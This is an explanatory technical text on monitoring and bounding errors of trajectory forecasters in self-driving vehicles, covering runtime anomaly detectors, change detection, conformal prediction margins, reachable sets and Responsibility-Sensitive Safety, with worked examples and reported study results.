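### Forecasting the second half of the past

In April 2026, *Forecasting the Past* raised the figure on Shifts from 56.8 to 71.0 per cent. A vehicle can't calculate the forecaster's loss while driving, because the loss depends on the future path, so the method uses the later part of the observed past instead.

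1. The monitor splits the past track in half. On Shifts, the five seconds of history contain 25 positions, which it splits into 12 and 13.
2. It stretches both halves by interpolation to the lengths the network expects.
3. The forecaster's own encoder, left unchanged, summarises the first half and the scene.
4. A separate decoder, trained only for this task, forecasts the second half.
5. The monitor calculates the loss $L_{\text{past}}$, which is minus the log of the probability that this forecast gave to the observed second half. The alarm score is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer:

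$$S=\lVert\nabla_h L_{\text{past}}\rVert_2.$$

The score measures how much the loss would change if those numbers changed slightly. The monitor does not change the original forecasts. In simulator tests, the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to calculate.

Oddly, the loss itself was barely better than chance as a warning signal, with an AUROC of 51.0 per cent. A simplified case shows how the loss and its gradient can differ. For a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mu$ is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. An error of 10 centimetres with a predicted spread of 10 centimetres therefore gives a gradient ten times as large as an error of 1 metre with a spread of 1 metre. The score thus gives extra weight to small errors in confident forecasts. This may help to reveal unfamiliar scenes, but the score may also partly reflect how slow or steady the traffic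 is, which can differ between cities for reasons unrelated to reliability.

In a test on Argoverse, the researchers removed one kind of driving from the training set and checked whether the monitor flagged it as unfamiliar. The table compares the monitor's AUROC, in per cent, with that of the best of three standard outlier detectors applied to the encoder's summary.

| Removed from training | Forecasting the past | Best outlier detector |
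|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| Left turns | 70.3 | 55.2 |
| Fast driving | 79.2 | 70.8 |

These results varied noticeably between runs, and the unfamiliar scenes often scored lower than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. An alarm triggered by high scores would then flag ordinary driving. Engineers could reverse the score, but they would need labelled examples of the unfamiliar scenes to know whether to do so. The researchers suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much data.

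They also tested the score as a collision warning in a simple traffic simulator, with equal numbers of safe and crashing episodes. One second before impact at an intersection, the score's AUROC was 96.1 per cent, against 67.9 per cent for the best alternative. That leaves very little time to brake, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in one second and would need all of that distance for an emergency stop.

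### Unfamiliar scenes and faulty forecasts

An AUROC of 71 per cent on Shifts means the monitor can often detect when the car is no longer in Moscow in dry weather. It doesn't show that the monitor can detect faulty forecasts, because the labels in this test describe only the place and the weather. Malinin and colleagues found that the average error rose by roughly a third in the new cities, so many forecasts there were probably as good as in Moscow. For example, a car on an empty straight road in Tel Aviv counts as unfamiliar, but its motion is easy to forecast.

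A forecast can also be faulty in a familiar scene. The articulated bus that the Cruise car hit was pulling out of a stop in San Francisco, an everyday event for a robotaxi there. A monitor designed to detect unusual scenes might well have raised no alarm.

Monitors that measure errors afterwards have a different limitation, because they detect that a forecast was wrong but not whether it was reasonable when it was made. Their alarms can still be useful while driving, since the vehicle has to react to a cyclist who swerves without warning even if its forecast was plausible. But engineers who want to fix the forecaster need to know whether the forecast was faulty.

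### Watching past errors for a change

One large error proves little, since people sometimes do unlikely things. A run of large errors is better evidence that something has changed. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, were the first to apply the statistics of change detection to forecast errors. Their monitor uses CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If $f$ is the distribution of errors in normal conditions and $g$ the distribution after a change, it updates a running total $W_t$ with each new error $e_t$:

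$$W_t=\max\left(0,\ W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right),$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose errors average 1 metre in normal driving and 2 metres after a change, with a standard deviation of 1 metre in both cases. The logarithm simplifies to $e_t-1.5$. In normal driving the total loses 0.5 per step on average and stays near zero. After the change it gains 0.5 per step on average, so with a threshold of 7 the alarm comes after about 14 steps. In an example from Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, with the same threshold but different distributions, the change came at step 490 and the alarm at step 504.

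A single normal distribution of errors is too simple for a drive that includes both city streets and a motorway. Guo and Su's 2025 study found that errors fell into a low and a high regime, with 6 to 42 per cent in the high one, depending on the dataset and forecaster. The number of nearby road users and their speeds did not reliably predict when errors would switch between regimes. A threshold suited to the motorway would cause constant false alarms in the city, while one suited to the city would make detection too slow on the motorway. Guo and Su's detector therefore estimates the current regime from the latest error and uses a separate threshold for each. However, it could misclassify a failing forecaster's large errors as normal for a busy street.

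### The DC-MMD detector

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, March 2026) presents a detector that also uses the order in which errors occur. Its name, DC-MMD, refers to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between two distributions.

Guo and Su model normal errors as switching at random between the two regimes. The probability of switching at each step ranges from 0.15 when cars follow each other on a motorway to 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians.

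The detector looks at pairs of consecutive errors, $x_t=(e_{t-1},e_t)$. If the forecaster switches between small and large errors more often, the distribution of pairs changes even when the overall mix of small and large errors does not. Engineers estimate the usual distribution of pairs, $\lambda$, from familiar driving.

**Blocks.** The detector cuts the stream into blocks of 50 errors and measures how far the pairs in each block, with distribution $\hat\mu$, differ from the normal ones:

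$$D^2=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

$X$ and $X'$ are random pairs from $\hat\mu$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random pairs from $\lambda$. The function $k$ is close to 1 when the two pairs it compares are similar and close to 0 when they are very different. If the two distributions are the same, $D$ is zero.

**Cumulative sum.** For each block $i$, the detector adds the discrepancy to a running total, minus an offset $\zeta$:

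$$W_i=\max(0,\ W_{i-1}+D_i-\zeta).$$

Guo and Su set the offset $\zeta$ to 0.05, the average discrepancy of normal blocks. A slightly higher value would be safer, because the total doesn't tend to fall during normal driving when the offset equals the average.

The detector raises an alarm when $W_i$ exceeds the threshold $b$. A higher $b$ means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. In theory, this trade-off is favourable, because the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with $b$, while the bound on the delay grows only linearly.

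Guo and Su tested DC-MMD on three sets of recordings and compared it with their 2025 detector. All figures are percentages. False alarms are the share of normal cases that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the abnormal ones.

| Recordings | AUROC, DC-MMD | AUROC, 2025 detector | False alarms, DC-MMD | False alarms, 2025 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorway) | 93 | 88 | 24 | 36 |
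| nuScenes (mixed urban) | 89 | 82 | 31 | 43 |
| ApolloScape (dense urban) | 84 | 77 | 39 | 51 |

Guo and Su created artificial abnormal cases to represent hazards such as snow or a failing sensor. They shifted positions in the observed tracks by up to 1 metre, half a metre on average, while keeping speeds and accelerations within normal limits. This multiplied the forecast error by about two and a half. The test is most convincing for a fault that persists in the tracks. It shows less about new cities, and very little about a single cyclist who turns unexpectedly, because one error does not change a whole stream. The forecasting models tested also date from 2019 and 2020.

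### How far the vehicle travels before the alarm

DC-MMD raised its alarm about 17.5 steps after the change, compared with 26.9 for the 2025 detector. The length of these delays on the road depends on how often the errors arrive.

| Errors per second | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 s | 24 m | 49 m |
| 2 | 8.75 s | 122 m | 243 m |

nuScenes labels its recordings twice per second. The table also assumes that each error is available immediately. If the monitor uses the average error over a six-second forecast, it has to wait up to six seconds more. It could use only the first second of each forecast, but errors over one second are small and harder to distinguish from noise.

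There are two reasons to treat the 17.5-step delay with caution. First, the detector as described checks its total only at the end of each 50-step block, so a change at the start of a block could not trigger an alarm for 50 steps. However, Guo and Su mention a sliding window when they discuss computing load, so their tests may have used overlapping blocks. Second, they give the mean time to a false alarm only as "about 2". If this is a base-10 logarithm, as in their 2025 study, it means 100 steps, or one false alarm every ten seconds at ten steps per second. Passengers would not tolerate false alarms that often, and raising the threshold to reduce them would lengthen the delay.

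### How many alarms would be genuine

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. On nuScenes, DC-MMD caught 95 per cent of abnormal cases but also flagged 31 per cent of normal ones. Guo and Su did not measure how common abnormal cases are in driving, but if 1 case in 100 were abnormal, about 97 per cent of the alarms would be false.

Of 10,000 cases, 100 are abnormal, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 3,069 of the 9,900 normal cases. Only 95 of the 3,164 alarms are genuine, or 3 per cent. In general, if $d$ is the detection rate, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of abnormal cases, the share of genuine alarms is

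$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+a\,(1-\pi)}.$$

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 31 to about 1 per cent for half the alarms to be genuine. It would have to be even lower if abnormal cases were rarer than 1 in 100, as they may well be on familiar roads.

### Errors that would change the plan

Many forecast errors don't endanger the vehicle, so a monitor can avoid needless alarms by ignoring them. Suppose the forecaster predicts that a car in the next lane will go straight. The error is dangerous if the car instead turns into the ego vehicle's lane. A turn the other way may produce an equally large displacement error, but it only gives the ego vehicle more room.

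*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that uses the planner's own cost function to separate dangerous forecast errors from harmless ones. The cost rises when other road users come close or a collision becomes imminent. The monitor draws sample futures from the forecast and calculates the plan's cost in each. It then calculates the actual cost at each time step and raises an alarm if this is higher than nearly all the predicted costs. If a car unexpectedly turns away, the cost falls, so there is no alarm.

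Suppose the engineer wants alarms only for costs in the top 5 per cent of the predicted distribution. With $M$ samples and an alarm whenever the actual cost reaches the $(n+1)$th highest of them, the probability of a false alarm is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}\,0.05^{i}\,0.95^{M-i}.$$

With 100 samples and $n=1$, this is 3.7 per cent. The guarantee covers only the uncertainty from drawing a limited number of samples, so it can't show that a cost in the top 5 per cent means real danger.

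For their main test, Farid and colleagues hand-labelled 2,568 short stretches of simulated driving and judged that 3.5 per cent contained a harmful forecast error. The table below compares their monitor with one that raises an alarm whenever a road user does something unlikely according to the forecast, using the best threshold for each. The last row is calculated from the other rows and the 3.5 per cent rate.

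| Measure, in per cent | Planning cost | Unlikely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 94.6 | 69.3 |
| Harmless stretches flagged | 8.4 | 45.9 |
| Harmful stretches missed | 7.9 | 24.5 |
| Alarms that are genuine | 28 | 6 |

In separate recordings of collision-free human driving, the monitor for unlikely behaviour flagged 58.5 per cent of cases, while the cost-based monitor flagged 5 to 6 per cent.

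The cost-based monitor depends on the forecaster to predict a sensible range of costs, however. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, used it in a simulator where the traffic behaved differently from the forecaster's training data, and it flagged all 96 scenarios. They propose *regret* instead, which compares what the vehicle did with the best it could have done given how the others actually moved. If $P(a)$ is the probability that the planner would choose action $a$ if it knew the others' real movements, and $\hat a$ is the action it took, the regret is

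$$\max_a P(a)-P(\hat a).$$

Forecasting that parked cars will turn produces a displacement error but no regret if the vehicle would have driven the same way with a correct forecast. Forecasting that a stranded lorry will pull away can lead to a collision and high regret. Only 35 per cent of the scenarios with the largest displacement errors were also among those with the highest regret. Engineers can calculate regret only once they know what happened next, so they use it to analyse recordings.

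### Measures of surprise

For a monitor that does run during driving, it matters how soon a surprising movement shows up. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, three Waymo researchers, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), compared ways of measuring this. The simplest is *surprisal*, $-\ln p$, which is the log loss under another name. It is above zero even when the most likely outcome occurs. Their alternative, *residual information*, compares the outcome with the most likely one:

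$$\ln\frac{\max_x p(x)}{p(x_{\text{observed}})}.$$

For a cyclist with a 70 per cent chance of going straight and a 30 per cent chance of turning, going straight has a surprisal of 0.36 but a residual information of zero. Turning has a surprisal of 1.20 and a residual information of 0.85.

Both measures react only once the road user has reached an unlikely position. A monitor can react sooner by comparing an old forecast with a new one for the same future moment. When a driver brakes hard, the car is at first still close to its expected position, but its forecast position two seconds ahead changes a lot. The usual measure of this difference, *Bayesian surprise*, also rises when a driver who has been signalling changes lane, even though changing lane and staying in lane were both expected possibilities. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore propose *antithesis*, which counts only outcomes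 that were unlikely under the old forecast and are more likely under the new one.

They showed the measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. These examples illustrate the idea but don't give a false-alarm rate. Comparing old and new forecasts also fails if the forecaster keeps making the same mistake. For example, Cruise's successive forecasts for the bus may have agreed with each other while the rear of the bus fell further behind its forecast position. A monitor that compared forecast and observed positions could have detected the error.

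Surprising behaviour also has to be relevant to the driver. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian crossing unexpectedly in a park beside a motorway, which should not concern a passing driver. They do not specify a rule for deciding what is relevant, but Farid and colleagues' cost function is one candidate.

*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses surprise to measure how interactive a scene is. It estimates how much other road users' paths would change if, for example, a vehicle suddenly braked, so a scene can score high even if nothing unexpected happened. This helps engineers choose test scenarios, but it doesn't show whether a moving vehicle's forecast is failing.

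### What the vehicle should do on an alarm

Guo, Banerjee and colleagues suggest handing control back to a human driver. A robotaxi has no driver on board, and even when a vehicle has one, an alarm helps only if that person can take over in time. Uber's operator in Tempe, for example, was looking at a phone. Guo and Su leave the vehicle's response to future work in both their studies.

Braking hard at every alarm would be dangerous. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues themselves describe a vehicle that wrongly expects a neighbour to move into its lane, brakes suddenly and risks being hit from behind, much like the Cruise and Zoox vehicles that braked for collisions that were not coming. Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are genuine, $H$ the harm that a response prevents when the alarm is genuine, and $C$ the cost of responding for nothing. Responding is worthwhile if

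$$pH>(1-p)\,C.$$

With $p$ at 3 per cent, the harm prevented must be more than 32 times the harm caused by a needless response. Easing off the accelerator or leaving a larger gap could meet that condition, but an emergency stop in dense traffic probably would not. This favours a graded response, and Guo, Banerjee and colleagues plan a system with several thresholds. At a low score the vehicle might slow slightly or widen its safety margins, and at a high score it might pull over.

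The right response also depends on what triggered the alarm. In an unfamiliar city, the learned forecaster may be unreliable for every road user, so the vehicle could drive more slowly everywhere or add a simple rule-based forecast as a check. If one cyclist has moved unexpectedly, the vehicle should give that cyclist more room and can treat other road users as usual. If a sensor is failing, a different forecaster won't help, because it would receive the same bad tracks.

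A monitor that raises too many false alarms to control the vehicle can still select recordings for engineers to review, because a false alarm then wastes only some of their time. Nakamura and colleagues retrained a forecaster on the 20 scenarios with the highest regret out of 76. On three other high-regret scenarios held back from training, the collision cost fell by 65 per cent, compared with 33 per cent after training on 20 random scenarios and 89 per cent after training on all 76. With only three test scenarios, the exact percentages are unreliable, but their order suggests that engineers with limited time should look at the high-regret recordings first.

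## Planning with bounds on forecast error

A runtime monitor checks whether each forecast can be trusted, but a correct result may come too late. A planner can do without this check by leaving enough room around every forecast to cover its likely error. *Conformal prediction* sets the size of that room from the forecaster's past errors. *Set-based prediction* computes every position a road user could reach within stated limits, such as a maximum speed, without using the learned forecast.

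### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction needs recordings that the forecaster has not trained on, known as the calibration set. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built it into a planner. For one time ahead, such as two seconds, the method works as follows:

1. Run the forecaster on each of the $k$ calibration recordings and note the displacement error.
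2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\delta$ and take the error with rank $p=\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$. This error is the margin $C$.
4. While driving, draw a circle of radius $C$ around the forecast position and plan a path that stays outside it.

With 999 calibration errors and a failure rate of 5 per cent, $p$ is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the margin is the 950th smallest error. If a new situation comes from the same source as the calibration recordings, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when ranked with the other 999. It therefore exceeds the margin only if it is among the 50 largest, which has a probability of 5 per cent.

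This argument holds regardless of how the forecaster works or whether its stated probabilities are right, but a poor forecaster results in a larger margin.

A planner's margins must hold at every future step together. For 10 steps, the planner can allow a failure rate of 0.5 per cent at each, because the chance that at least one margin fails is at most the sum of the ten rates, which is 5 per cent. The rank at each step rises to 1,000 × 0.995, so the margin is the 995th smallest of the 999 errors, and only four are larger. For 100 steps, the allowed failure rate at each step falls to 0.05 per cent and the rank rounds up to 1,000. There are only 999 errors, so the margin becomes infinite.

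Splitting the failure rate is usually too cautious, because a forecast that is badly wrong at 2 seconds will probably be wrong at 2.1 seconds too, and the sum counts this as two separate failures. In one of Lindemann and colleagues' simulations, with three pedestrians, all the margins held in 498 of 500 test cases, although 95 per cent would have been enough. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, instead use a single score for each recording:

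$$R=\max_{\tau}\frac{\lVert \hat y_\tau-y_\tau\rVert}{\sigma_\tau},$$

where $\hat y_\tau$ and $y_\tau$ are the forecast and recorded positions at step $\tau$, and $\sigma_\tau$ is a scale such as the typical error at that step. If $C$ is the 950th smallest of these scores, the margin at step $\tau$ is $C\sigma_\tau$, and all the steps are covered together without splitting.

The method also works for a forecast with several modes. The engineer measures the distance to the nearest mode, and the planner must avoid a circle around every mode. For the cyclist in the first example, the straight path missed the recorded left turn by 5 metres after three seconds, while the left-turn path missed by 1 metre. If 30 per cent of cyclists turn there, a 95 per cent margin around the straight path alone has to be about 5 metres. Two circles of about 1 metre could also cover 95 per cent of cases and leave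 the space between them free.

### What the guarantee covers

The formal guarantee is

$$P\left(\lVert \hat y-y\rVert\le C\right)\ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where the probability is taken over the draw of the calibration recordings and the new situation. It is an average over situations like those in the calibration set, and does not mean that this cyclist has a 95 per cent chance of staying inside the circle.

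Suppose nine in ten calibration scenes are on straight roads, where the margin holds 99 per cent of the time, and the rest are at junctions. The overall rate is still 95 per cent if the margin holds in only 59 per cent of the junction scenes. An engineer can calibrate junctions separately, but similar recordings are scarce, which also makes calibration hard to check.

Coverage also depends on which data happen to be in the calibration set. In a vehicle forecasting experiment, *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) repeated the calibration 500 times with different data. Standard methods averaged the intended 95 per cent coverage, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, give a formula for this variation. With 999 forecast errors in the calibration set and an intended failure rate of 5 per cent, an engineer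 can be 99 per cent confident that the true coverage is above about 93 per cent.

Low failure rates require a lot of data. With $k$ recordings, the smallest failure rate that gives a finite margin is $1/(k+1)$, so 999 recordings can't support a rate below 0.1 per cent. A rate of one in a million requires 999,999 recordings, and the margin is then the largest error among them.

The margins also apply only to the objects and moments included in the calculation. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which applies the method to robots, notes that its guarantee does not cover the time between the chosen steps. If the steps are half a second apart, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres between them. The guarantee does not ensure that the robot can find a safe response either. If the circles block every path, the planner has no safe path, even though its margin is valid.

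### Margins in simulated and recorded traffic

Lindemann and colleagues also tested their planner in the driving simulator CARLA, at a junction with four pedestrians. It failed to keep the required safety distance in one of 100 runs, while the theory allowed five on average. The pedestrians followed paths generated beforehand, so they could not react to the car. The planner also departed from the theory in several ways. For example, it could violate a margin, with a penalty, when it found no other solution. The method worked well in this simulation, but the result doesn't confirm the theorem.

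Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrated the planner's estimate of its clearance, the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and any other road user over the next four seconds. An overestimate counts as an error whatever its cause, including when the forecaster left out a road user. They used 150 real recorded drives from nuPlan for calibration and another 150 for testing.

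The table compares two ways of estimating clearance, one from a single forecast and the other from the average over the worst tenth of the sampled futures. For each, it shows how much had to be subtracted from the estimate and how many planned paths still had a clearance of at least zero.

| Clearance estimated from | Target coverage | Subtracted | Paths still clear | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
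| Single forecast | 90% | 1.43 m | 69% | 93% |
| Worst tenth of futures | 90% | 0.03 m | 87% | 97% |
| Single forecast | 95% | 3.66 m | 41% | 97% |
| Worst tenth of futures | 95% | 0.24 m | 84% | 97% |

The 3 centimetres in the second row are only part of the safety margin, because an estimate based on the worst tenth of futures is already cautious. The share of paths still clear is a fairer comparison, and it also favours this estimate. A forecaster that describes unlikely futures well can therefore make the vehicle less hesitant at the same level of coverage.

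When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately at 90 per cent, the single forecast needed a correction of 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. The pooled correction of 1.43 metres is larger than necessary for Pittsburgh and too small for Singapore. With only 50 calibration drives per city, a few large errors determine these values, so they may be poor evidence about the cities themselves.

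The people in these recordings also moved the same way whatever path the planner chose. Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for continuous driving. They tried a simpler, uncalibrated version in 50 simulated scenarios. Its average minimum clearance was 1.24 metres, against 1.22 for the unmodified planner, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement.

### When people react to the vehicle

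Adding a margin changes how the vehicle drives, and people may respond to the change. For example, if a more cautious car leaves larger gaps, more pedestrians may step into them. The forecaster's errors then no longer resemble those in the calibration set. Recalibrating changes the margin, which changes the driving again.

Binny and Dixit simulated planning with bounds on forecast error, using vehicles that avoid one another. In the runs with two vehicles, only the ego vehicle kept a margin, and the target rate of misses (positions outside the margin) was 15 per cent. In the runs with three vehicles, all of them kept margins, and the target was 10 per cent.

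| Margin | Collisions, two vehicles | Misses, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Misses, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | – | 35.2 | – |
| Calibrated once | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 40.4 |
| Recalibrated in rounds | 0.5 | 12.4 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Recalibrated, forecaster retrained | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 7.1 |

Calibrating once gave a margin that was far too large with two vehicles and far too small with three, so engineers can't tell in advance whether a margin will be too large or too small. The oversized margin sometimes led to deadlock, and the ego vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 90.5 per cent of runs, compared with about 97 per cent for the recalibrated versions. With three vehicles, four positions in ten fell outside the margin, but few runs ended in a crash, partly because the planner kept replanning.

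Recalibration isn't guaranteed to settle. With three vehicles, the margins without retraining began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for the reaction before each change of plan. Let $r$ be the current margin, $q$ the margin that the latest errors call for, and $\kappa$ the most that a person's path could change, in metres, for each metre of change in the margin. The new margin $r'$ must satisfy

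$$r'\ \ge\ q+\kappa\,\lvert r'-r\rvert.$$

If $q$ is below $r$ and $\kappa$ is below 1, the smallest solution is $(q+\kappa r)/(1+\kappa)$. For example, if the vehicle starts with a margin of 2 metres, the latest errors require only 0.5 metres, and $\kappa$ is 0.25, the next margin is 0.8 metres. The extra 0.3 metres allows for the pedestrian's response to the vehicle driving with a smaller margin.

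In a simulation of one car and one pedestrian, a margin fixed at the start was about 0.54 metres, and its coverage fell to nearly zero. With the allowance, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres and kept to the 90 per cent coverage target. The simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so many positions outside the smaller margin may have been harmless.

The method must start with a margin that is already safe, and the simulation ran each plan 1,000 times before updating it. A company could collect that much data between software releases, but it would also need a reliable value of $\kappa$ for real people, some of whom react far more strongly than others.

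### Margins for changing conditions

A new city or a change in the weather can break the same assumption even when other road users do not react. Rahaman and colleagues therefore widen the margin from $C$ to $C+\rho$, which keeps the original coverage if each error in the new conditions is at most $\rho$ metres larger than a corresponding error in the calibration set. To keep $\rho$ small, they train a generative model to produce artificial errors for the conditions that the vehicle observes, such as the current traffic density, and calibrate on those errors.

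The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other road users, whose sideways movement increased across ten environments. Margins from fixed calibration data led to frequent safety violations when the planner made a single plan at the start. Replanning prevented many of the collisions, even where coverage was poor. The corrected margins met the 90 per cent target throughout.

But the engineer still has to estimate $\rho$, which requires some data from the new conditions or similar ones. Planning with the number of artificial errors this target required took up to half a second per step, while each simulation step covered an eighth of a second.

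An adaptive margin needs no estimate of the shift. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, update the working failure rate $\delta_t$ after every observation:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\delta_t+\gamma(\delta-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last position fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, $\delta$ is the target and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5 per cent and $\gamma=0.01$, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the margin larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so it takes 19 successes to cancel one miss.

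The average miss rate over time approaches the target even if traffic changes. With these settings, it exceeds the target by at most 1 percentage point after 600 steps, or one minute at ten steps per second. The theorem covers only forecasts one step ahead, which is a tenth of a second at that rate. The misses can also occur close together. A margin could hold for 57 seconds on an empty road, fail for 3 seconds at a junction, and still meet a 5 per cent target. A change detector of the kind described earlier could warn of such a run, but only after several misses.

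Dixit and colleagues simulated a drone that dodges a thrown frisbee. With a target of 2.5 per cent, the planner found no solution in 16 per cent of runs, often because the margin had grown suddenly. In the other runs, the drone avoided the frisbee 99.2 per cent of the time and kept about a fifth of the distance that a more cautious earlier method kept.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) gave a learned controller adaptive estimates of forecast error as inputs, and ran it on a real robot. In simulated crowds like those in training, the robot reached its goal in 96.9 per cent of runs and had less than a third as many collisions as with earlier methods. Because a learned controller chooses the movements, a guarantee about the size of the forecast errors would not guarantee that the robot's path is safe.

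### Every position a road user could reach

Set-based prediction calculates the set of positions a road user could reach from limits on its motion, rather than from past forecast errors. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) combines two such sets for cars. The first follows from the tyres, which limit acceleration in every direction. If a car's acceleration can't exceed $a$, then after time $t$ it must be inside a circle of radius $\tfrac12 at^2$ around the position it would have reached at constant velocity. The second contains the positions the car can reach if it follows its lane and keeps below a maximum speed, such as 110 per cent of the speed limit. If it does, it must be in the overlap of the two sets.

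The table applies this to a car that travels at a speed limit of 50 km/h, can accelerate or brake at 8 m/s², and does not reverse. The figures are for the car's centre.

| Time ahead | Sideways reach, physics only | Length covered, physics only | Length covered with lane and speed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m each way | 8 m | 5 m |
| 2 s | 16 m each way | 32 m | 18 m |
| 3 s | 36 m each way | 66 m | 34 m |

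By three seconds, the physical set covers both sides of the street and the buildings along it. The rules reduce it to a 34-metre strip of one lane. Without the rules, the ego vehicle could rarely pass an oncoming car.

Pedestrians' movements are harder to bound. Suppose a person can run at 3 metres per second in any direction. An ego vehicle at 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop, and in that time the person can cover 6 metres. The vehicle would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement, unless its engineers assume that pedestrians stay there or cross only at crosswalks. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for people who crossed outside crosswalks.

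To remove illegal behaviour from a reachable set, engineers must do more than delete the forbidden positions. If a car is behind a slow lorry on a road with a no-passing sign, the lane in front of the lorry is a legal place to be, but the car could get there only by overtaking. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) therefore removes the behaviour that breaks the rule, which can leave a smaller set than removing only the forbidden regions.

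Some designs also account for legal but inconvenient behaviour. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020), for example, includes possible lane changes by other vehicles. It also draws a rectangle around the sets at each pair of neighbouring time steps to cover the movement between them.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) works out the worst case in advance for common situations such as following another car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, notes that a car surrounded by others can't rule out every collision. RSS instead turns the legal duty of care into formulas. The paper also requires these rules to be useful, because a car that tried never to affect anyone else would block traffic.

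The central rule for cars that follow one another is a minimum distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car may accelerate or brake freely while it keeps this distance. If the gap becomes too short, the car must make a set manoeuvre, called the proper response, within a fixed reaction time.

The distance follows from a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The car behind accelerates at $a$ for the whole reaction time $\rho$, then brakes at a gentler rate, $b_{\min}$. If their speeds are $v_f$ and $v_r$, the gap must be at least

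$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}.$$

Two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when the car in front brakes hard at 8 m/s² and stops in 12.1 metres. The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, covering 7.2 metres, then brakes gently at 4 m/s² and stops in another 27.7 metres. The required gap is 7.2 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres.

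The required gap depends heavily on the assumed limits. If the plan has the car behind brake at 8 m/s² too, the gap falls to 9 metres. That suits dense traffic better, but it leaves no braking in reserve. With the 23-metre gap, if the car in front hit something and stopped dead, the car behind could still stop in time by braking at 8 m/s² instead of the planned 4.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) as a set of rules mathematically proven to prevent collisions for any car that follows them. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the proof requires every road user in the situation, not only the ego vehicle, to follow the RSS principles.

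### When someone breaks a rule

In Cruise's left-turn crash, the other driver was going at about 40 mph. A reachable set capped at 110 per cent of the 25 mph limit would have covered speeds only up to 27.5 mph. Over three seconds, a car at 40 mph travels 54 metres, 17 metres past the end of that set. A set limited to legal behaviour would also have excluded the driver's path, because the driver went straight on from a right-turn lane.

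The guarantee no longer applies to a road user who breaks a rule. The planner can respond if it detects the violation early enough. For instance, it could measure a driver's speed and, if the driver is speeding, stop assuming that the car will stay under the speed cap. A cyclist who rides legally until suddenly swerving across the road gives no such warning.

Engineers could drop the rule for everyone from the start, but the vehicle would then have to drive more cautiously on every trip. Raising the speed cap from 110 to 160 per cent would have covered this driver's speed, but the Cruise car would also have had to wait for much longer gaps at every left turn. Which violations a vehicle must allow for is partly a question for standards.

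### How the two methods fail

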